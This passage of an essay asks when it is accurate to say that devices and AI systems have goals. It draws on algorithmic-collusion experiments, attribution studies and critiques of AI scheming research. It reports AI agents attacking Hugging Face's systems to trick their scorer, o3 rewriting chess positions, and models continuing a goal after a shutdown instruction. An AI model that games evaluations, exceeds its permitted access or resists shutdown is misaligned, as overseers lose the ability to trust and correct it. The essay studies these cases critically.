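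The programs used Q-learning. For each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices, a program stored 15 estimates, one for each price it could charge next. Each estimate covered the firm's present and future profits, with later profits counting for less. After every period, the program moved one estimate part of the way towards the profit it had just made plus the discounted value of its best option in the new situation. With a learning rate of 0.15, a new value of 90 would lower an estimate of 100 to 98.5. At first the programs chose prices at random, and over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

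Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the results as follows:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.7 and 0.9 across the settings tested. It was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

To rule out the possibility that prices were high simply because the programs had failed to learn to compete, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period and then let it follow its own strategy again. The other program responded by cutting its price too. For example, when both had settled on a price of 1.78 (each unit cost 1 to make), the other program lowered its price to about 1.54. In most cases, prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. More than 95% of the time, the forced cut reduced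 the profits of the firm that made it. For instance, a firm that earns 10 a period at the high price might earn 14 when it undercuts, then 6 and 8 during the price war, for a total of 28 instead of 30.

After some small forced price cuts, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This looks more like punishment than a return to rest, because a marble nudged up the side of a bowl doesn't climb higher before it rolls back. Comparisons with other programs support this reading. Programs with no memory of past prices couldn't punish a past price cut, and they learned to price almost competitively. When the researchers made the programs care much less about future profits, the gain fell to 0.16, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for most of what remained.

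These experiments show that coordination doesn't require messages. It did require each program to respond to what the other had done, which the programs without memory could not do. A punishing price cut works by taking customers from the rival, and it would do that even if it had no meaning, although the prices could be called signals because each program could see the other's. Messages don't guarantee coordination either, since the heater and the cooler could exchange readings every minute and still work against each other.

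In 92% of sessions, the pair returned to its usual prices from every one of the 225 possible starting points. This could suggest that the pair had a goal, but the results for unequal firms count against that goal being to earn as much as possible together. When one firm had lower costs, the two would have earned most in total if that firm had expanded and the other had contracted. Instead, the less efficient firm got a disproportionate share of the gain, and the two earned less in total than they could have. When one firm's costs were half the other's, the profit gain was 0.76.

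The programs' own goals explain more. In about half of the main sessions, neither program could have done better by changing its strategy alone, and in the rest they were usually close to that point. Calvano and colleagues also paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered to not quite its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Coordination on particular prices belonged to the old pair, but each program kept pursuing profit with its new partner.

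Later researchers have examined how much the result depends on a program's design. The economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes analysed pricing programs that, like those in the 2020 experiments, learn only about the price they have just charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those programs explored prices mechanically, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. They are defending their own finding, so their reply carries less weight than an independent replication would. The main experiments also took hundreds of thousands of periods, or several years if prices changed every few minutes.

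If firms used such programs, they would have the purpose of making a profit, but nobody might have the purpose of keeping prices high by punishing undercutting. *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) defines algorithmic collusion as something programs learn without human intervention, oversight or even knowledge. The Volkswagen engineers, by contrast, knew what their software was for.

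### Devices together with their users

Suppose the boiler breaks down in January. The sensor still works, and the controller keeps sending an "on" command that has no effect. The household plugs in an electric heater and the room returns to 20 °C, so the system that made up for the failure includes the people. They would also correct the setting if the installer had mistyped it as 25. The controller keeps the room at the right temperature from minute to minute, but keeping it there over weeks takes both the controller and the household.

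In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) describes AI based on artificial neural networks as an extension of human action. He rejects both the idea that it is only a tool and the idea that it is like a human being. He argues that people give it purposes partly through the data it learns from, since the texts they write carry their intentions. In his view, an AI system always needs people outside it to give it a purpose in the first place.

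This fits a heating assistant built on a language model quite well. It fits the window sensor and the pricing programs less well, because the sensor hasn't learned from anyone's words and the programs learned only from simulated profits. People still chose what these devices were for, but the maker view already includes that. Noller also does little to rule out that a system could start with someone else's purpose and later acquire its own.

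If the household is part of the system that keeps the room warm, it is hard to say why the gas company isn't, since its prices influence the set point. The broken boiler suggests that the system includes only the people who would act if the room got cold. The household would, and a neighbour with a key might, but the gas company would not.

Actor-network theory, an approach from sociology, draws the boundary much more widely. It counts any person or thing that affects what happens as an actor. In *Do objects dream of an internet of things?*, Mitew applies the theory to connected devices that exchange data with no person present. One of his examples is Brad, a toaster from a design project. Brad exchanges data with other toasters about how often people use them, plays pranks when its household neglects it, and eventually demands a move to another home. Mitew also cites a telecommunications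 report that defines an actuator as the means by which an agent acts on its environment, and he observes that this notion of agency leaves out intention.

The approach is useful for listing everything that contributed to a result, including parts that designers and users overlook. It is much less useful for finding purposes, because the magnet on the window frame and the wind that blew the window open both make a difference to the boiler. Brad's departure may go against its household's wishes, but its designers intended it. Calling devices actors is also only one way to describe them. *What is the Internet of Things?* (Siemers, 2020) sorts descriptions of connected devices in the literature into twelve categories, including "a social actor" and "a business opportunity".

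### Beer's maxim

The British management consultant Stafford Beer, who worked in the cybernetic tradition, held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", a maxim he used in 1979 and often repeated. He saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. He gave the example of a car company that moved spare parts between repair shops so slowly that his car developed new faults while he waited. The company may have wanted to keep less money in stock, but to Beer, as a customer, it was a system for not supplying spare parts.

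By this maxim, the purpose of the heater and the cooler is to hold the room at 21 °C and waste electricity. The obvious objection is that the maxim makes every stable side effect a purpose, including humming and making the electricity meter run faster. Worse, a window sensor with a flat battery would have the purpose of sending nothing, so it could never malfunction.

Beer admitted that some of his examples might be absurd, and he held that observers impute purposes to systems. He meant the maxim as a starting point for people who would otherwise rely on official aims and good intentions, and it is good advice for them. A household that checks its electricity bill will discover waste sooner than one that trusts the labels on its machines. But the maxim is much too broad as a definition of purpose.

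A narrower rule would count an effect as a system's purpose only if the remaining parts work to keep it when one part fails. The two heaters with a shared set point meet this rule, unlike the heater and the cooler. The pricing programs are harder to classify. They restored their high prices after a forced cut, even when the cut lasted five periods. But if one program permanently undercut the other, the other would presumably learn to protect its own profit instead.

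The answer can also change when the system includes people. If the cooler breaks, the waste stops, and neither machine does anything to bring it back. But if the landlord sells the tenants their electricity and replaces the cooler every time it breaks, the waste has a purpose that belongs to the landlord.

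## When talk of purposes explains and when it misleads

A tenant who finds the heater and the cooler running at once may tell the landlord that the two machines are fighting. This description is useful because it leads the landlord to check the two temperature settings instead of looking for a broken part. But it would mislead him if he expected one of the machines to give up. People often describe devices this way long before they know how the devices work, so it matters when such descriptions can be trusted.

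### How readily people see purposes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film and asked them to write down what happened. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living beings, mostly people.

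Heider and Simmel planned every movement of the shapes, so a student who says that the large triangle is chasing the small one has noticed a pattern that they put there. She is wrong only if she thinks the triangle itself has a purpose. The shapes had no faces, voices or limbs, so the experiment shows how little it takes to prompt such a description.

Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, tested how people explain the behaviour of iCub, a child-sized robot with a face and hands. They made 34 short picture stories about the robot, each paired with a mechanical explanation of its behaviour and a mental one. One pair described the robot as grasping the closest object or as being fascinated by tool use. The 106 participants moved a slider towards the explanation they preferred, from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental). They averaged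 about 41, leaning slightly towards mechanical explanations. The ratings don't show what participants believed, because they had only two sentences to choose from, and some may have preferred "fascinated" because it made a better story.

*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviews 155 empirical studies. People tend to attribute mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and more readily still to other people. How readily they attribute them to robots depends on their own age and motivation, and on the robot's appearance and behaviour. Studies that ask people for their opinions sometimes conflict with studies that measure their behaviour or brain activity.

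The fact that a purpose comes naturally to mind is weak evidence that a device has one. A heating controller with a friendly face would probably seem more purposeful than the same controller in a grey box.

### Names that promise too much

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his own field against "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a part of a program will do. A programmer who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND has not shown that it understands anything. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince himself or anyone else that it understood.

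Suppose the heating controller's window rule is in a routine called SAVE_HEAT, a name that describes the household's purpose. If an engineer renames the routine R7, she is less likely to assume that it checks whether the house saved any heat. If she also renames the temperature routine, a careful reader can still find its feedback loop. McDermott's test is therefore fair because it removes only the purposes that came from the name.

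People now call whole products "agents". Facal (2026), in the symposium report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, observes that the spread of AI is changing how people describe what machines do. Soulier (2026) argues against extending the word "agency" to machines. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that agency is a status people give to others in particular social settings rather than a property of an individual, so it can vary with the observer. In a 2024 study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot came to regard it as something like an agent, and others did not.

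This account explains well who gets treated as an agent, but it is less convincing about goal-directed behaviour. Whether a room returns to 20 °C after a draught doesn't depend on who is watching. Timaite and Castelle are more convincing when they object to talk of AI models with "increasing agency", as if there were a single scale. Even the formal measures of goal-directedness score a system only for a particular goal.

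### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach apes to use language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. In the 1960s two researchers taught signs to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. The animals may have been making signs almost at random until they got what they wanted, which would explain the record at least as well as the idea that they were using language.

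Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions and mental terms that the results do not support. One study reported that language models cheat at chess. Summerfield and colleagues accept this for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking because a model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might just as easily have played badly.

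Another study concluded that models often "know" when someone is evaluating them, because they could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a program that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether the computer it runs on is indoors.

A control condition can settle many of these cases. Suppose a heating assistant sends a household daily reports of its gas use, and 12 of the 100 reports sent after wasteful days understate the amount. The household may say that the assistant is hiding the waste. If 11 of 100 reports sent after frugal days also understate it, ordinary error explains nearly all of the underreporting. If only one does, the suspicion is worth following up.

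Some experiments give a model a goal, then a conflicting instruction to shut down, and find that it sometimes continues pursuing the goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model wavers there too, the original result may be alarming mainly because of the story around it. The comparison is useful but less reassuring than it might seem, because a system that wavers about dessert may also waver about shutting down, where it matters more.

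They allow that researchers may reasonably credit a model with a belief or goal if it behaves as something with that belief or goal would. But they complain that many studies use mental terms before excluding simpler explanations.

### What avoiding the words can hide

People who avoid words like "goal" can also make mistakes. Suppose engineers train a learning controller to produce good readings on a thermometer in the hall at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. It learns to open the hall radiator at 6.40 each morning and evening and to leave the other rooms cold. When an engineer adds a noon reading and trains the controller further, it also opens the radiator at 11.40. She can accurately describe each change as a valve opening at an unsuitable time, and correct them one by one.

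A colleague says instead that the controller is working to produce good readings, not a warm house. If he is right, and she moves the thermometer to the kitchen and lets the training continue, the kitchen will become warm at the right times and the hall will go cold. She couldn't have predicted that from her list of valve times. She could avoid saying that the controller wants anything by saying that training strengthens whatever improves the readings, but she would still be describing what the behaviour is for.

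Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that this kind of mistake is worrying because modern AI systems lack the superficial features by which people recognise agents, yet can process information in sophisticated ways that work against people's goals. The pricing programs that learned to punish a rival's price cuts are an example. Nearly everyone who watches two triangles moving on a screen sees a quarrel, but a shopkeeper who saw only two columns of prices would probably not notice that one program was punishing the other.

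The objections to describing devices as having purposes are mainly reasons to check such descriptions. Attributing the wrong purpose to a device can lead an engineer to expect abilities it lacks, and failing to attribute a purpose it has can leave her surprised by every new instance of the same fault.

### The motive in the August 2026 report

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the program that would score them so that they could trick it, and were less interested in stealing answer keys. They based this on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, most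 of which other AI agents read and analysed for them.

The news site The Decoder had earlier given a different account, based on OpenAI's first statement, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But agents that wanted only the answers should have lost interest once they had a way to produce them. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents found such a way within hours and carried on because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got their answers.

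That belief was false, since OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Someone who knew only how the real scorer worked would have expected the agents to hand in their answers and stop. To predict what they did, one has to know how they represented the scorer. I think this is the strongest evidence for describing the agents in terms of beliefs and goals, because they were responding to a check that did not exist.

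The report's count of motives is weaker evidence. An AI program tagged the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and an agent could have several tags. It tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for a solution or for records of earlier attempts at the tasks, so at least 86 had both tags. The tags show that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer, but by themselves they can't show that this interest mattered more than interest in solutions. Wijk and colleagues add that they had no time to check the tags in detail. In a summary with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) makes the more cautious claim that learning about the scorer was the most common reason.

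Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what influences a model's behavior. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models changed their answers after researchers gave them a hint, but often didn't mention the hint in their reasoning. So the agents in July may have been influenced by things they never wrote down. Their talk of plans may also have been only role-play. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explains that the investigators at first couldn't tell whether the agents' talk of "holds" and "vetoes" did anything or was "weird play-acting". They decided that it did something after tracing whole projects through the messages and transcripts. This shows that the words guided what the agents did next, though it doesn't refute the role-play view.

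OpenAI's own report puts more weight on a disposition than on a motive. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, it says a key driver was that the agents rarely "gave up", even when their tasks appeared impossible. Cotra adds that, according to OpenAI, training had directly rewarded some of the habits involved, though she thinks it can't have rewarded the plan as a whole. These explanations are compatible with the one about the scorer, because persistence explains why the agents kept going, while their beliefs about the scorer explain where they directed the effort.

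Another disagreement is about what would bring the behaviour back. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggests that a test about hacking may have led the models to act like hackers. Cotra thinks the impossible tasks mattered more, because OpenAI described similar cheating in a biology task for which the agent lacked a working tool. Researchers could compare the two explanations by giving the same model solvable hacking tasks and impossible tasks on other subjects. Nobody has done this with the model mainly involved, because OpenAI withdrew it. The investigators' terms also excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

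The motive fits the record well, but it was proposed after the event and nobody has tested it in new conditions. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild" and discussed what had been surprising about it. An explanation proposed afterwards may still be right, but fitting known behaviour is an easier test than predicting it.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) uses stronger language, including the headings "They built an organization" and "They sacrificed their own". The agents themselves used the word "sacrifice", but some of those that took risks for the others believed that they would fail anyway, and at least one withdrew when the risk seemed too high for the benefit. Saying that they sacrifice themselves for the group would therefore lead readers to expect sacrifices that some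 agents would not make. More accurately, they sometimes gave up what they thought was a small chance of success when they expected the others to gain a lot.

### Four questions to ask first

Someone about to say that a device "wants" something or "is trying" to do it can ask four questions:

1. Does the claim predict what the device will do in conditions that nobody has tried yet?
2. Can the device's messages be wrong, and if so, about what?
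3. By whose standard does the device fail when it fails?
4. Would a mechanical account predict its behaviour as well?

There is little reason to say that the window sensor wants anything. If it wanted to save heat, we would expect it to try something else when the boiler stayed on, and it doesn't. Its message can be wrong, so we can reasonably say that it *reports* an open window, but a false alarm is a failure only by the household's standard. The rule that the sensor sends a message when the magnet moves away gives us every correct prediction that "it wants to save heat" does, without the false one about the boiler.

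A robot vacuum cleaner is a less simple case. Suppose its owner says that it is trying to clean the whole floor, then moves a sofa and uncovers a dusty strip. A robot that updates its map will clean the strip, as she predicted, but one that keeps its first map will go on steering around the place where the sofa stood. Before she moved the sofa, she could not have told the two robots apart. When the second robot sends the message "cleaning complete", this is true of the floor on its map but false of the floor in her flat, which is the only one that matters to her. An engineer can predict the first robot's route from the rule that it visits every free square it has not yet visited. This rule is close to what the owner said, with the floor divided into squares, so here the mechanical account supports her description instead of replacing it.

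With a heating assistant built on a language model, the hard part is often telling which goal it has. While the gas meter works, an assistant that tries to use less gas behaves like one that tries to get a low reading. If the meter sticks at a low figure, the first should report the fault and keep saving gas, while the second has no reason to do either. If the assistant says nothing, the household still needs to compare how it handles another fault it could have noticed, such as a broken doorbell. If it fails to mention the doorbell just as often, it may simply be bad at noticing faults.

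The assistant's messages, unlike the sensor's, can also be wrong about its own reasons. If it writes, "I trusted the meter because it looked accurate", it may be wrong about both the meter and why it trusted it. As with the sensor, the household decides what counts as failure. But talk of goals is the best available tool for everyday prediction of the assistant's behaviour, provided that people name the goal and keep testing it against others. Nobody can forecast its next step by following billions of calculations, and saying that it produces likely text is true but far too vague. A yes to the question about prediction therefore supports the claim that the assistant's behaviour is goal-directed, but the question about failure is still needed to find out whether the purpose is its own.

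### Having a goal and being responsible

Timaite and Castelle's most practical objection is that a company that persuades the public its AI models are agents may be able to shift blame for harm from itself to the models. Hipólito (2026) likewise argues that the label "Agentic AI" obscures human choices and institutional incentives, and that authority remains with the people and institutions that have the power to act, correct and justify.

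This is a strong reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that machines have no goals. A dog that steals a roast from a neighbour's kitchen plainly wants the meat, but its owner still has to apologise and pay for it. To be responsible, the dog would have to be able to understand that the roast was not its own, give a reason for taking it, and make amends. Having a goal requires none of these abilities. People can also be responsible for harm that was nobody's goal, as when a landlord forgets to have a boiler serviced. In the Volkswagen case, the software had no intention to deceive, yet people at the company were responsible for what it did.

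An accurate statement about a machine's goal can even increase its developer's responsibility. Cotra says that roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks in the July test were impossible, according to an estimate by the test's authors, and that OpenAI had trained the agents to persist even when tasks looked impossible. If a developer knows that such agents will look for ways to trick a scorer, it can foresee that they will do so when it gives them more impossible tasks. It would have a better excuse if the behaviour consisted of unrelated accidents.

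"The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer" is an acceptable explanation, but it leaves out who set the tasks, who trained the agents and who was supposed to keep them isolated. An investigator who wants to prevent another attack needs to know the agents' goal. A court deciding who should pay for the damage would also need those other facts, but it would not have to settle whether the agents literally wanted anything.
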